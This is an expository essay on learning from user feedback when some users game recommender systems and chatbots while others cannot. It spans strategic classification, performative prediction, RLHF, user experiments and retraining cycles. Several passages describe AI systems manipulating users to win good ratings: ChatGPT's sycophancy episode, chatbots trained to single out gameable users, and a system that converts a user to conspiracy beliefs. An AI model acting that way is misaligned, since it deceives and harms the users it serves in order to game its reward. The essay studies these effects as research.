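# Learning from feedback when some users game the system and others cannot

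## How a system learns from its users, and two ways the data can bend

Recommender systems, chatbots and many other online services adjust to their users through feedback, such as ratings, clicks, viewing time, or a choice between two answers. Developers usually treat this feedback as a measure of what people want, but it can mislead them in two ways. First, a *strategic user* chooses responses partly for their effect on what the system will do later. For example, a listener might skip a song they like so that the service won't play ten more of the same kind. A *non-strategic user* responds to what is in front of them without considering how the system will use the response. Second, the system can change what its users believe, want or choose, and then collect feedback from the people it has changed.

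Computer scientists study the first problem mostly under the name strategic classification, and the broader effect of models on their own data under the name performative prediction. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, have been more concerned with how systems influence users.

### Once round the loop

A chatbot, for instance, starts as a language model trained on a large body of text and on example answers that people wrote. The model produces pairs of answers to the same question, and people pick the better answer in each pair. The chatbot's developers use many of these choices to fit a *reward model*, a second model that scores any answer. They then adjust the chatbot until its answers score higher, release it, and collect responses to the new version. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) treats this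 procedure as a statistical problem in which each comparison is a noisy measurement of a hidden reward.

The usual bridge from comparisons to scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, then

P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Equal scores give a probability of one half. A lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of two points gives 0.88. Developers use the formula in reverse to estimate the lead from people's choices. If 73 people out of 100 choose A, the best-fitting lead is ln(73/27), or about 0.99. Scores of 1 and 0 fit the choices exactly as well as scores of 101 and 100, so, as Liu and colleagues point out, comparisons identify differences in reward but not its level. A developer can learn from them that A beats B, but not whether both answers are bad.

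Now suppose that 20 of those 73 people switch to B. The count becomes 53 to 47, and A loses nearly all of its fitted lead, which drops to about 0.12. The 20 may still prefer A but want to push the system towards answers like B. Or an earlier version of the chatbot may have persuaded them that B is better. The counts and the fitted rewards are the same in both cases.

In the next stage the developers train the chatbot to maximize its average reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The penalty is a multiple of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. It is needed because the reward model is only an estimate, and a chatbot optimized hard against it ends up exploiting its errors. The penalty limits how far one round of training can move the chatbot, but it does not correct a reward that the feedback has already skewed.

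In the textbook version, paid annotators make the comparisons. Ordinary users give cruder signals, but for free and in great numbers. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the resulting loop: collect conversations with the current model, record the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, retrain, redeploy, and repeat. Recommender systems have long worked this way, with clicks or minutes watched as the signal.

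Chatbot companies have also tried learning from user feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy*, a post-mortem on an April 2025 update to ChatGPT, reports that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. The company's early assessment was that this and several other changes may together have made the model sycophantic, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model that predicts how often users will give an answer a "Love" reaction. Across ten past updates, the predicted rate had a correlation of 0.95 with the live rate. Accurate predictions don't make these reactions a good training target, and the paper warns that its reward model, used alone, would over-weight a narrow quality, mainly positive tone.

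### Users who bend the data

Many standard methods for interpreting feedback assume that a person's reaction to an item depends on the person and the item, not on the algorithm that selected it. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023) calls this the exogeneity assumption. If it holds, a skipped video is a plain sign of dislike.

Cen and colleagues replace the assumption with a repeated game. The platform first commits to an algorithm. In each round it makes a proposition, such as showing a post or offering a driver a ride. The user responds, both collect a payoff, and the platform updates its beliefs about the user by Bayes' rule. A "naive", or non-strategic, user picks the best response to each proposition without considering its effect on later rounds. A strategic user picks a pattern of responses for its long-run payoff, after the platform's beliefs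 have settled. For example, a Facebook user may skip a post that interests them because they expect a click to fill their feed with similar ones, and the platform then wrongly records a lack of interest.

Strategic classification is the older formal treatment. It concerns people who face a decision and can alter, at a cost, the features on which the decision depends. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, set it up as a game between a "Jury" and a "Contestant". Jury publishes a classifier f, which outputs +1 for accept and −1 for reject. Contestant starts with features x and may change them to y at a cost c(x, y), and so chooses the y that maximizes

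f(y) − c(x, y).

Contestant gains 2 by going from rejection to acceptance, so it changes its features only if it can get accepted at a cost of less than 2. Jury wants its verdicts to be correct for the original features.

Their everyday example is a school that finds that the number of books in a household is a good predictor of a child's success. Once parents learn that the school uses this number, they can buy books that nobody reads. Suppose the school admits children from homes with at least 100 books, and each book costs a family 0.04 units. A family with 60 books pays 1.6 for the 40 it lacks, while a family with 40 would have to pay 2.4 for another 60 and decides not to. The child from the first family now looks like a stronger applicant, though their abilities haven't changed.

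*Gaming* means changing what the system observes to get a better outcome, without changing what the observation stands for. The second condition matters because much strategic behaviour is harmless or even beneficial. Podimata's 2025 survey, *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality*, contrasts a borrower who opens more credit cards, which doesn't make them more creditworthy, with one who pays off old debt, which does.

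I think results about admissions and lending only partly carry over to feedback, because the incentives differ.

Loan applicants all want to be approved, whether or not they qualify, but users of a recommender want different things from one another and generally want the system to identify their preferences correctly. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) makes this distinction, placing users who shape their feeds closer to people seeking a correct decision than to people seeking a favourable one, because they are trying to help the algorithm learn their preferences. A platform can therefore learn more about a user from a deliberate click than from a spontaneous one.

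### Models that move their own data

Performative prediction, a field that dates from 2020, leaves open why the data changes and starts from the fact that it does. Its central device is the *distribution map*, D. Write θ for a model. D(θ) is then the distribution of data that appears once developers deploy θ. Write Risk(θ, D) for the average error of θ on data from a distribution D. The *performative risk* of a model is its error on the data that its own deployment produces:

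PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ)).

*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) distinguishes two ways for a model to be best. A model is *performatively stable* if no other model has a lower error on D(θ), with that data held fixed. Developers who retrain on the data get the same model back. A model is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest performative risk, where each model is judged on the data it would itself produce. Neither property implies the other. Stability is much easier to check, because developers can collect current data, refit the model, and see whether the error falls. To certify optimality, they would have to know how people would behave under models that nobody has deployed.

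Data can shift even when no user manipulates the system. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) uses car navigation as an example throughout. A concert ends, an accident has half blocked the main road, and the app predicts that a country lane will be fastest. Everyone takes the lane and jams it, though no driver was trying to fool the app. A forecast would be stable if it sent just enough cars down the lane to make the forecast come true.

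Video recommendation works in the opposite direction, since a high forecast tends to fulfil itself. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, writes the average response to an item as the sum of two parts:

average response = stable signal + β × the model's prediction.

The *stable signal* is the part of the response that does not depend on the deployed model, such as the effect of the video's quality. The *feedback coefficient* β is the amount by which the average response moves when the prediction moves by one unit. Suppose that viewers would watch a video for 4 minutes without promotion and that β is 0.5. The platform predicts 4 minutes and promotes the video based on that prediction, and viewers watch for 6. Retraining raises the prediction to 6, and viewers watch for 7, then 7.5, and so on towards 8. At 8, a stable point, the prediction is exactly right and retraining changes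 nothing. Half of those minutes come from the platform's promotion, but a developer who looks only at the model's accuracy cannot tell. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers for this reason.

They also split performative risk into two parts, which they call learning and steering. A platform can lower its error by finding out what viewers like (learning) or by pushing them towards habits that are easier to predict (steering).

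### Gaming and influence

Gaming and *influence* both make the data depend on the model, and strategic classification is formally a special case of performative prediction. A user who games a system keeps the same preference but deliberately gives feedback that departs from it. Influence occurs when the system's outputs change the belief, mood or preference behind the feedback, or leave out something the user needed to know. This can happen without anyone intending it, and the user's feedback can still be sincere.

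*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives an example in which an AI system can, at each step, show a man called Bob conspiracy material or leave him alone. Bob always rates honestly. He dislikes the material at first and rates his first exposure at −100, but that exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later one at +100. If the system shows him the material at every step, his ratings total −100 after one step, zero after two and +100 after three. Over any horizon longer than two steps, the system therefore maximizes the total of the ratings Bob gives at each step by converting him.

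Scoring everything by Bob's *initial* preferences would avoid the conversion, but if he had started out as a conspiracy theorist, the system would keep showing him conspiracy theories indefinitely. The example uses invented numbers, and it shows that an incentive exists but not how strongly any real system acts on it.

Williams and colleagues call users "gameable" if a system can influence them, through harmful means, to give positive feedback. The term can confuse readers because it means that the system games the user. *Influenceable user* is the clearer term for anyone whose feedback, beliefs or preferences the system can change. Williams and colleagues list several reasons for imperfect feedback, including short-sightedness, limited knowledge of what the chatbot has done, and deliberate steering by users who want harmful behaviour. Users who steer the system this way are strategic, so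 both strategic and influenceable users can give bad feedback.

### What "cannot game" covers

Some people cannot game a system because they do not know how it works. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2021) describes a field experiment in Kenya with an app that rewarded participants if it guessed that they had a high income. Participants who saw the weights in the decision rule tended to change their behaviour in the right direction, though their responses varied widely. Those who did not see the weights often failed to do so.

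Other people know the rule but lack the means to act on it, like the family with 40 books. Still others have both the knowledge and the means, but react to the post or the answer without considering how their reaction will affect next week's feed. These problems need different remedies. Publishing the algorithm might help the Kenyan participants, but it would not help the family.

None of the three determines whether a system can change the person's mind. Someone who doesn't know how a recommender works may have tastes that no feed will change, and someone who carefully trains their feed may still fall for a chatbot's flattery. *The Confidence Game* (2026), which deals with people who delegate tasks to AI agents, uses "naive" in another sense, for a user who takes an agent's reports at face value. Its "sophisticated" user knows the agent's reporting rule and responds accordingly. This kind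 of naivety is about trust, and is closer to being easily influenced than to being unable to game the system. The same people may well have several of these properties, but that would need to be tested.

### The puzzle

In strategic classification, non-strategic people provide the reliable data. Jagadeesan and colleagues define non-strategic agents as people who keep their features the same whatever model the decision-maker deploys. In a population made up only of such people, D(θ) is the same for every θ, so the data is clean by definition. If strategic agents are also present, retraining may never settle, but the non-strategic agents' data is not the cause. In work on influence, by contrast, unguarded users are the ones the model sways. Using simulated users, Williams and colleagues found that training could teach a chatbot to single out gameable users even when they made up only 2% of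 the population.

Much of the conflict comes from the definitions. In strategic classification, a non-strategic agent has a feedback coefficient β of zero. A viewer who watches whatever is at the top of the page is also non-strategic, but has a β of 0.5 in the example above, because the viewer responds to the model without planning to. Assuming a β of zero is reasonable for household books, since a family that ignores the admissions rule will own as many books with the rule as without it. The assumption is much less reasonable for feedback, where people react to material that the model selected or wrote.

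One conjecture is that the optimizer influences non-strategic users most, because a person who never asks why an item is on the screen is unlikely to correct for the reason it was shown. The conjecture would be wrong if understanding a system gave little protection against its influence, or if strategic users, who by definition adapt to the model, were influenced more.

The other conjecture is that feedback from non-strategic users is less trustworthy than it looks. It looks trustworthy because nobody has shaped it to influence the system, but a sincere response can still be a poor guide to what the person would want with more knowledge or time. This could be true even if the first conjecture were false, since ignorance and short-sightedness can spoil feedback even if both groups have equal influence. Cen and colleagues show that data from strategic users under one algorithm is a poor guide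 to their behaviour under another, so non-strategic feedback could still be the better of the two.

No published study appears to test both conjectures in one population. The evidence comes from lending models, recommender feeds and chatbots with simulated users. A finding from one setting applies to another only to the extent that the people in both are non-strategic for the same reason.

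## How strategic users shape their feedback, and how common they are

Researchers have run one large lab experiment and a few surveys, mostly about music and short videos, to find out how often users shape their feedback, for example by skipping songs they like.

### Two ways to respond to a song

*Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* cuts the repeated game of Cen and colleagues down to T steps, so that an experiment can test it. At step t the service recommends an item Z_t, and the user's response B_t, such as listening for 50 seconds and pressing "like", earns them a payoff U(Z_t, B_t). The naive policy is to

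choose the B that maximizes U(Z_t, B).

A strategic user also has a belief about the algorithm, that is, about how each response will change later recommendations. The strategic policy is to

choose the pattern of responses that maximizes the expected value of U(Z_1, B_1) + … + U(Z_T, B_T), given that belief.

If T = 1, there are no later recommendations to influence, so the two policies are the same. A user with a mistaken belief about the algorithm is still strategic, and their feedback will fit that belief.

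Suppose a service plays a song that a user enjoys but would not want to hear all day. Listening to a song like this is worth 1, skipping it is worth 0, and listening to one of their favourite kinds is worth 2. The user believes that listening will fill the rest of the session with similar songs, while skipping will bring their favourites. Over ten songs, listening gives a total of 10 × 1 = 10 and skipping gives 0 + 9 × 2 = 18, so a strategic user skips, while a naive user listens. With only two songs left, both choices give 2, and with one left the strategic user listens too.

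Now suppose the user believes that the service counts likes and ignores listening time. They can listen without pressing "like" and earn 1 + 18 = 19. Their tastes haven't changed, but the service records a full listen instead of a skip. A naive user's behavior wouldn't depend on their beliefs about the algorithm or the length of the session. Researchers can therefore vary what people believe about the algorithm and whether they expect any recommendations from it.

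In the original theory of Cen and colleagues, strategic users care only about their payoff after the platform's beliefs have settled, so a platform can't stop them from strategizing by waiting before it uses new data. When several outcomes are possible, these users assume the worst one, and they subtract a penalty for the effort of departing from naive behaviour.

### The music-player experiment

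*Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* reports an experiment with 750 people recruited online, who used a music player built for the study. Excluding people with technical problems, failed attention checks or extreme values left 657. Each participant had two five-minute listening sessions, in which the player chose songs at random from chart hits in 16 genres. Nothing participants did affected what they heard, so any systematic difference between groups had to come from the instructions.

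The researchers varied the instructions in two ways. For the Incentive condition, they told half of the participants that the player would learn their tastes and recommend songs to them at the end, and the other half that the study was about what people in general like. For the Information condition, just before the second session, they told some participants that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to "dwell time", the time they spent on each song. They told the rest nothing new.

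Participants told that likes mattered rated 11.7 songs on average, against 6.4 for those told that dwell time mattered. The abstract reports a 1.9-fold difference, but the two averages give 1.8. Those given no new information were in the middle, about three ratings from either group. The dwell-time group also seemed to vary their listening times more, staying with some songs and dropping others quickly, but this difference was not significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

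Expecting recommendations also changed participants' behaviour. Those who expected them gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes, skipped 3.0 more songs within the first five seconds, clicked 6.9 more times on the player's other controls, and spent less time on each song. They seem to have sacrificed some enjoyment to give the algorithm more information.

Participants may have done what they thought the researchers wanted, such as pressing "like" to be helpful after being told that likes matter. The researchers give three reasons to doubt that this is the main explanation. First, the dwell-time instructions never mentioned likes, yet that group used them less. Second, each participant saw only one version of the Incentive instructions, which did not reveal what the player recorded. The prospect of recommendations still increased clicks on controls that no instruction had mentioned. Third, younger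 and older participants responded with different actions, which a general wish to please would not obviously produce.

The argument is more convincing for the Incentive condition than for the Information condition. If people use information about the algorithm to get better recommendations, it should have the largest effect on those who expect recommendations. The researchers looked for this interaction and found no strong evidence of it. They suggest that people already believe likes are what count, and so use them more when they have something to gain, whatever the instructions say. Part of the Information effect may instead be ordinary cooperation by people who had nothing to gain.

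Both age groups strategized, in different ways, though the researchers had expected participants under 35 to do it more. When they expected recommendations, younger participants added 5.6 quick skips and older ones only 1.3. Older participants added more ratings and control clicks, though these age differences were not statistically significant. Experience, or interest in music, seemed to matter more than age. Frequent users of music services added 4.7 ratings when they expected recommendations, and infrequent users added 1.5.

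The incentive made active users more active but hardly changed the behavior of the least active ones. The share of participants who rated more than 20 songs rose from 6% to 17% when they expected recommendations, while the share who rated at most one song stayed at about 15%. That share fell to 4% when the researchers told people that likes counted. At least some of the people who look non-strategic in this experiment therefore seem to have lacked information about the algorithm, rather than the will to influence it.

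Participants' reports of their own behaviour were also unreliable. Those who said they had not changed how they interacted between sessions still gave more ratings when told that likes mattered, and fewer when told that dwell time did. Their response was indistinguishable from that of participants who said they had changed. Strategizing may partly be a habit, which would make it hard to measure by asking people about it.

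### How many people do it on real platforms

The experiment compares group averages, so it can't show how many people strategized. It also gave participants an explanation of the algorithm, which real platforms rarely provide, and music is a low-stakes choice compared with news or work. Because the songs were random, participants couldn't improve their feeds during the sessions or discover from the songs they got that their theories of the algorithm were wrong.

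*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large field experiment on a platform that ran a temporary campaign to promote social good. The campaign changed what users did, the recommender learned from the changed behaviour, and engagement remained higher after the campaign ended. This suggests that a short-lived change in behaviour can have a lasting effect on a live feed. The same could be true of strategic behaviour, although these users weren't necessarily trying to influence the recommender.

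The evidence on how many users are strategic comes from surveys. After the music experiment, the researchers asked participants whether they ever "talk" to their algorithm or "hide" things from it. About 47% of the answers described definite strategizing, 28% did not, and 25% were unclear. Some people kept several accounts or used private browsing. One participant hated a Blink-182 song but gave it a thumbs-up because they love the band and wanted more punk. They explained, "Sometimes you gotta play along with the algorithm."

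The 47% figure is uncertain. The question gave examples of strategizing, which may have prompted people to say yes. The classification also varied: ChatGPT classified the answers in ten separate sessions, and the share of "yes" answers had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points between sessions. The same answers could therefore show a clear majority of strategic users in one session and a small minority in another.

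Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata (2023), in *Recommending to Strategic Users*, surveyed 100 American TikTok users and found that about 60% did something to curate their feeds. This includes people who press "not interested" on videos that don't interest them, which is strategic in the sense that they do it for its effect, but is also accurate feedback. Another question, closer to the kind of strategizing that misleads a platform, asked whether people would behave differently if TikTok had a private mode that did not record what they watched. Of the 100, 28 said they would watch different things. Ten of them had in mind content they didn't want associated with them, which is more about privacy. The other 18 said they would watch videos they now avoid because these would clog their feeds, or would explore more widely.

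So the estimated share of TikTok users who are strategic ranges from under 20% to about 60%, depending on what counts as strategic. Both surveys recruited from websites where people do small online tasks for pay, and such people may well think about algorithms more than most. On the other hand, the TikTok respondents were older than typical TikTok users.

Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz (2023), researchers at Google, are more sceptical. In *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems*, they expect users "for the most part, to behave non-strategically", and think that content creators have much more reason to strategize. Their position paper offers no survey data on this. Much of the disagreement is also about what "strategic" means. In one of their examples, a listener picks a track they don't much like because they expect it to lead to better tracks by the same artist. If the listener trusts the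 service to act in their interest, Boutilier and colleagues call this planning, not strategy. Under Cen and colleagues' broader definition, that listener is strategic, and so are the participants who gave likes to songs they hated.

Surveys also estimate how many users strategize, which is different from the share of strategic clicks in the data platforms learn from. If 47% of users strategize, that share could be far lower, because someone who sometimes hides things from an algorithm may still respond without thinking to nearly everything they see. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) models a user whose deliberate side, "System 2" in psychologists' terms, commits to a way of engaging that will steer the algorithm. A real person who does this only when paying attention will send both strategic and naive feedback from one account.

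### Why minorities exaggerate their differences

Haupt and colleagues also use a three-phase signalling game to model what strategic viewers do to a recommender. In a signalling game, one side has private information and reveals it through its actions.

1. The platform commits to a policy, a rule that takes the number of clips of each type that a user has watched and returns the type of content to recommend. Users know the rule.
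2. In the "cold start", the platform shows new users a mixture of content to learn their tastes. Each user decides what share of each type to watch.
3. The platform applies its rule, and users live with the recommendations.

In the cold start, watching a clip that the user enjoys is worth 1, watching one that they don't enjoy is worth −1, and skipping is worth 0. If a user enjoys a share θ of the clips of some type and watches a share a, the best they can expect per clip shown is

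2 × min(θ, a) − a.

Someone who enjoys half of all cookery clips gets 0.5 per clip by watching only those, and nothing by watching all of them or none. Honest viewing, a = θ, is therefore best if users care only about the cold start. Once they care enough about the third phase, honest viewing by everyone stops being an equilibrium, provided that the platform serves at least two types of content, nobody is indifferent between them, and nobody likes all or none of any type. The platform and its users have the same goal in this model, but the problem arises because the platform treats viewing as honest while users are looking ahead.

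Suppose a majority and a minority both enjoy mainstream content, but each group also has its own favourite type. A minority user who watches some mainstream clips but happens to watch no minority clips during the cold start looks like a majority user, and will get the majority's favourites from then on. Minority users can reduce this risk by skipping mainstream clips they would enjoy, or by watching every minority clip, including those they don't enjoy. In the equilibrium that Haupt and colleagues describe, minority users do both and majority users watch honestly. The behaviour reinforces itself, because once minority users avoid mainstream clips, anyone who watches them looks even more like a majority user, so the next minority user has more reason to avoid them.

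The numbers in the worked example are slightly inconsistent, since the formula for the minority's share gives more than one half, but the general mechanism doesn't depend on them. For populations of two types, Haupt and colleagues also argue that each member of a group that distorts its viewing would do at least as well if the other members watched honestly. When the others exaggerate, the platform gets too extreme a picture of the group, and a member with ordinary, mixed tastes is harder to recognize as part of it.

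The survey hints that people reason this way. When Haupt and colleagues asked which video respondents would watch to get more sport content, most picked beard-cutting or weight loss. To get less make-up content, most chose American football or weightlifting. More than half explained their choices by associations with gender, and people who use stereotypes to steer their recommendations will look more stereotypical in the data than they are.

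One remedy in the paper is an "automatic incognito mode", in which the platform promises to ignore what people watch in the mainstream category. Minority users can then enjoy mainstream content without risk, but the platform has less evidence about who they are, and recommendations may get worse. Haupt and colleagues also suggest that platforms can take explicit signals, such as likes and follows, more or less at face value, since users don't have to give up content they enjoy to send them. The music experiment casts doubt on this. Participants' clearest adjustment was to their likes, and users can press a button strategically without giving up any content either.

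Strategic users don't always act for themselves. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) cites research on TikTok users who followed accounts and shared their videos to counter what they saw as the suppression of marginalized groups. In *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025), Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata surveyed 100 recommender users, and 32 said they had deliberately engaged with or avoided content to influence other people's feeds.

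They use a model to explain how this could work. Many recommenders predict one person's tastes from other people's by compressing a large table of users and items into its strongest patterns. A small group with unusual tastes forms a weak pattern, which the compression can discard, so its members get whatever is popular. If enough mainstream users boost a niche item, the pattern becomes strong enough to be kept and the minority gets better recommendations. If they boost it too much, the recommender starts to wrongly treat them as members of the minority. Fedorova and colleagues simulated such a campaign with data from the book site Goodreads. Recommendations for the targeted niche readers improved significantly and overall accuracy barely changed, although the campaign involved 80% of the readers who mainly liked popular books.

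### When strategic behaviour helps the platform

Strategic feedback can also make up for a platform's crude model of its users. Cen and colleagues show this with a film service whose model allows for only three kinds of user: those who click only on horror, those who click only on comedy, and those who click on anything. The service gains 1 for every click. The user gains 1 for clicking on a film they like and loses 1 for clicking on one they dislike.

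Suppose the service has ten horror films and ten comedies, and a user likes eight of the horror films and two of the comedies. None of the three models fits this user, so the service's model is *misspecified*. If the user is naive, they will eventually click on one of the two comedies. A user who clicks only on horror would never click on a comedy, so the service concludes that this user clicks on anything and recommends both genres equally. The user then likes half of what they see, and each recommendation earns the user and the service 0.5 each on average.

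A strategic user ignores the two comedies. The service classifies them as a horror fan and shows them almost nothing else. They now like 80% of what they see, and both sides earn about 0.8. The user gave false feedback about two films, and the service makes better recommendations as a result. Cen and colleagues prove more generally that a platform with a fixed algorithm does at least as well with strategic users as with naive ones if the two sides' payoffs are identical. They prove the same for some cases where the payoffs only partly agree.

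The difficulty starts when the platform changes something. Suppose the service considers showing toxic films only a hundredth as often, and its filter catches all the horror films and the eight comedies that the user dislikes. The user's best plan would then be to click only on the two remaining comedies, which would soon fill nearly the whole feed. If the service picked 1% of its recommendations at random, clicks per recommendation would rise to about 0.96. But its records show no clicks on comedies from this user, so it forecasts a fall to about 0.72 and may well drop the idea. With a naive user, it would at least have had records of some clicks on comedies.

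A better model of users can lower the service's payoff, for a related reason. Cen and colleagues show that this can happen when the service adds a fourth kind of user to its list. The new kind may match the strategic user's behaviour more closely than "horror fan" does, but lead to a feed the user likes less. The user can then no longer get the horror feed by ignoring comedies, and may switch to behaviour that earns the service fewer clicks.

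### Steering chatbots

Nearly all of this evidence is about recommender systems. There is little evidence about chatbots, and no study from 2025 or 2026 appears to measure how often people use ratings or memory to steer them.

Chatbot users do have the means to strategize. ChatGPT can keep memories from one conversation to the next, and *Promptile* (2026), a paper on reusing prompting strategies, notes that users can delete these memories, switch the feature off or open a temporary chat. A temporary chat works much like the private browsing that some participants in the music study used to protect their recommendations. But strategizing requires some belief about what the system does with the input, and many people's beliefs about chatbot memory are vague. *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) found that some users thought of memory as a temporary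 store for a single conversation, others thought of it as an extension of the training data, and some said they did not understand it. Someone who thinks that memory ends with the conversation has no reason to change what they say to influence the next one. However, the study was about privacy and did not measure steering.

Deleting a memory can change the user's own next conversation, while a thumbs-down may go into training a model that millions of people share, where one vote makes almost no difference. If chatbot users behave like the strategic users in these models, they should try to steer the chatbot more through memory than through ratings. Organized groups would be an exception, as would paid annotators, whose comparisons each affect training far more.

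## What happens when a model is retrained on a mixed population

Platforms usually collect strategic and non-strategic feedback in one stream and retrain on all of it, without knowing which is which. In strategic classification, this mixture can prevent retraining from ever converging. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove this for a simple case, in which even a tiny share of non-strategic people is enough to destabilize a stable classifier.

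### Why no threshold is stable

In this case, a decision-maker uses a single feature, such as a credit score, and accepts everyone at or above a threshold. People with higher scores are more likely to be qualified. If nobody games, the best threshold is the score at which a person is equally likely to be qualified or unqualified. Nobody's qualifications change, and a random share p of people never change their score either. Everyone else knows the threshold exactly and raises their score to reach it whenever acceptance is worth more to them than the effort.

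Proposition 2 of the paper concerns thresholds that are stable at least against small adjustments. If nobody games (p = 1), the even-chance score is the only stable threshold. If everybody games (p = 0), there are also stable thresholds, all higher than the even-chance score. If some people game and others don't, no threshold is stable.

In data collected after the decision-maker deploys a threshold, the strategic people who started a little below it have all moved up to it. They cluster exactly at the threshold, leaving fewer people just below, all of them non-strategic.

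If the threshold is above the even-chance score, the people at the top of the gap are more likely to be qualified than not, so the decision-maker can reduce errors by lowering the threshold slightly to accept them. On the current data this has no downside, because the gap contains no strategic people. If the threshold is at or below the even-chance score, most of the crowd is unqualified, because its members came from still lower scores. The decision-maker can reject them all by raising the threshold slightly. In both cases a small change lowers the error, so the threshold isn't stable.

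If everyone games the system, the gap is empty and lowering the threshold gains nothing. A threshold is then stable as long as at least half of the crowd is qualified.

### Fifty steps up, one step down

Jagadeesan and colleagues also simulate retraining on 100,000 people. Half are qualified, with scores centred on 1, and half are unqualified, with scores centred on 0, so the even-chance score is 0.5. The paper plots the paths without listing the turning points, but a formula in the proof gives them once the costs are known. The numbers below assume that scores in each half have a standard deviation of one third, acceptance is worth 1, and each unit of movement costs 1. Strategic people will therefore move up by at most 1.

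Suppose that 1% of people are non-strategic and that the first threshold is 0.5. About 46,000 strategic people move up to 0.5, and 93% of them are unqualified. Retraining raises the threshold to 0.51, just above this group. On data from the old threshold, the change removes about 43,000 wrong acceptances and adds 3,300 wrong rejections. But once the new threshold takes effect, nearly the whole group moves up to 0.51, and each further round of retraining raises the threshold by another 0.01. Each increase puts the threshold out of reach for a few more of the people who started lowest, nearly all of them unqualified, so the qualified share of the group slowly grows.

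After 50 rounds the threshold reaches 1. Half of the crowd is now qualified, so turning it away would gain nothing, and if everybody gamed, retraining would stop here. But 1,000 people don't game, and about 250 of them have scores between 0.5 and 1. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 would let in 217 qualified people and 33 unqualified ones, a net gain of 184 correct decisions. Retraining therefore drops the threshold to 0.5 in a single step. Strategic people with scores as low as −0.5 can now get in, total errors jump from about 25,000 to about 46,000, and the threshold starts rising again.

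The mistake is to assume that strategic people will stay at 1 after the threshold has dropped.

The size of the cycle depends on p. Write N(a, b) for the number of qualified people minus the number of unqualified people who started with scores between a and b. The upper turning point is the threshold t that solves

p × N(0.5, t) + (1 − p) × N(t − 1, t) = 0.

The first term is the gain from accepting the non-strategic people in the gap. While most of the crowd is unqualified, the second term is negative, and its size is the gain from rejecting the crowd. The threshold drops when the first gain is larger than the second.

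| Share of non-strategic people | Upper turning point |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.00 |
| 10% | 0.98 |
| 50% | 0.89 |
| 90% | 0.70 |
| 99% | 0.57 |

At one end of the table, a few gamers in a mostly honest population cause only a small oscillation between 0.50 and 0.57, while at the other end, a few honest people among gamers cause a cycle of almost the largest possible size. A smaller p reduces the gain from lowering the threshold, but retraining always picks the threshold with the lowest error, however small its advantage.

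This sensitivity depends on a strict definition of stability. With 1% non-strategic people, lowering the threshold from 1 to 0.5 appears to offer an improvement of less than 0.2 percentage points. A developer who ignores such small gains would stay at 1 and not see the cycle. But 1 is still not a good threshold, because 1.5 would cut the errors to about 7,000, though it would turn away 467 of the 500 qualified people who don't game. Retraining can't stay at 1.5, because the gap below it contains many qualified non-strategic people whom the decision-maker could seemingly accept without adding errors.

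Another option is to use a random mixture of models instead of a single stable one. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, study "no regret" learning algorithms, whose average error approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight. They prove that a random choice among the models such an algorithm has produced is approximately performatively stable, whatever the distribution map, and that the approximation improves as the average regret shrinks. This result should apply to the population in Proposition 2. But it guarantees only that no fixed threshold would do much better on the data the mixture produces, and the threshold of 1 shows how many errors such a guarantee can allow.

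### When gamers make mistakes

The cycle depends on a crowd at the threshold and a gap just below it, and both come from the assumption that gamers move exactly to the threshold. Two common ways of relaxing that assumption don't eliminate the cycle. If gaming is harder for some people than for others, that changes who moves but not where they move. If people only roughly maximize their payoff, they may overshoot the threshold but will never stop short of it, so the gap remains.

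Jagadeesan and colleagues propose a model called *noisy response*, in which each person responds perfectly to a slightly wrong threshold. The person perceives the threshold θ as θ + η, where η is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. If the true threshold is 1, someone who thinks it is 0.9 makes the effort to move to 0.9 and still fails to get in. Someone who thinks it is 1.2 moves to 1.2, or gives up if that takes too much effort. As a result, the crowd spreads out and some of it fills the gap.

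The overall data now changes gradually with the threshold. If the threshold moves by d, the share of people in any range of scores changes by at most d/(2σ). The paper's simulation of noisy response uses σ² = 0.1, so moving the threshold by 0.1 changes any such share by at most 16 percentage points. With σ = 0.01, the bound for the same move would be 500 points, which is uninformative because a share can't change by more than 100. Behaviour is then close to the perfect response again.

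*Aggregate smoothness* is the property that matters for stability. It concerns the error of a second model on the data that a first model produces. The response is smooth in this sense if the slope of that error, as the second model varies, always exists and changes continuously with both models. The proof that a stable point exists uses a rule in which a developer nudges the deployed model in the direction that reduces error on its own data. If the response is smooth, this rule is a continuous map from the set of possible models into itself, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves at least one model unchanged. At that model, the developer has no reason to make a small change.

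Locally stable models still exist for every p when non-strategic people are added, because their data doesn't depend on the model and a weighted average of two smooth responses is also smooth.

The theorem doesn't show that retraining will find one of these models, and it doesn't rule out that a large change could do better. In the simulation, noise reduced the large swings, and when everyone was strategic the threshold settled lower than under perfect response. The best threshold for the decision-maker is also lower when people respond noisily, which reduces social burden, the average cost to qualified people of being accepted.

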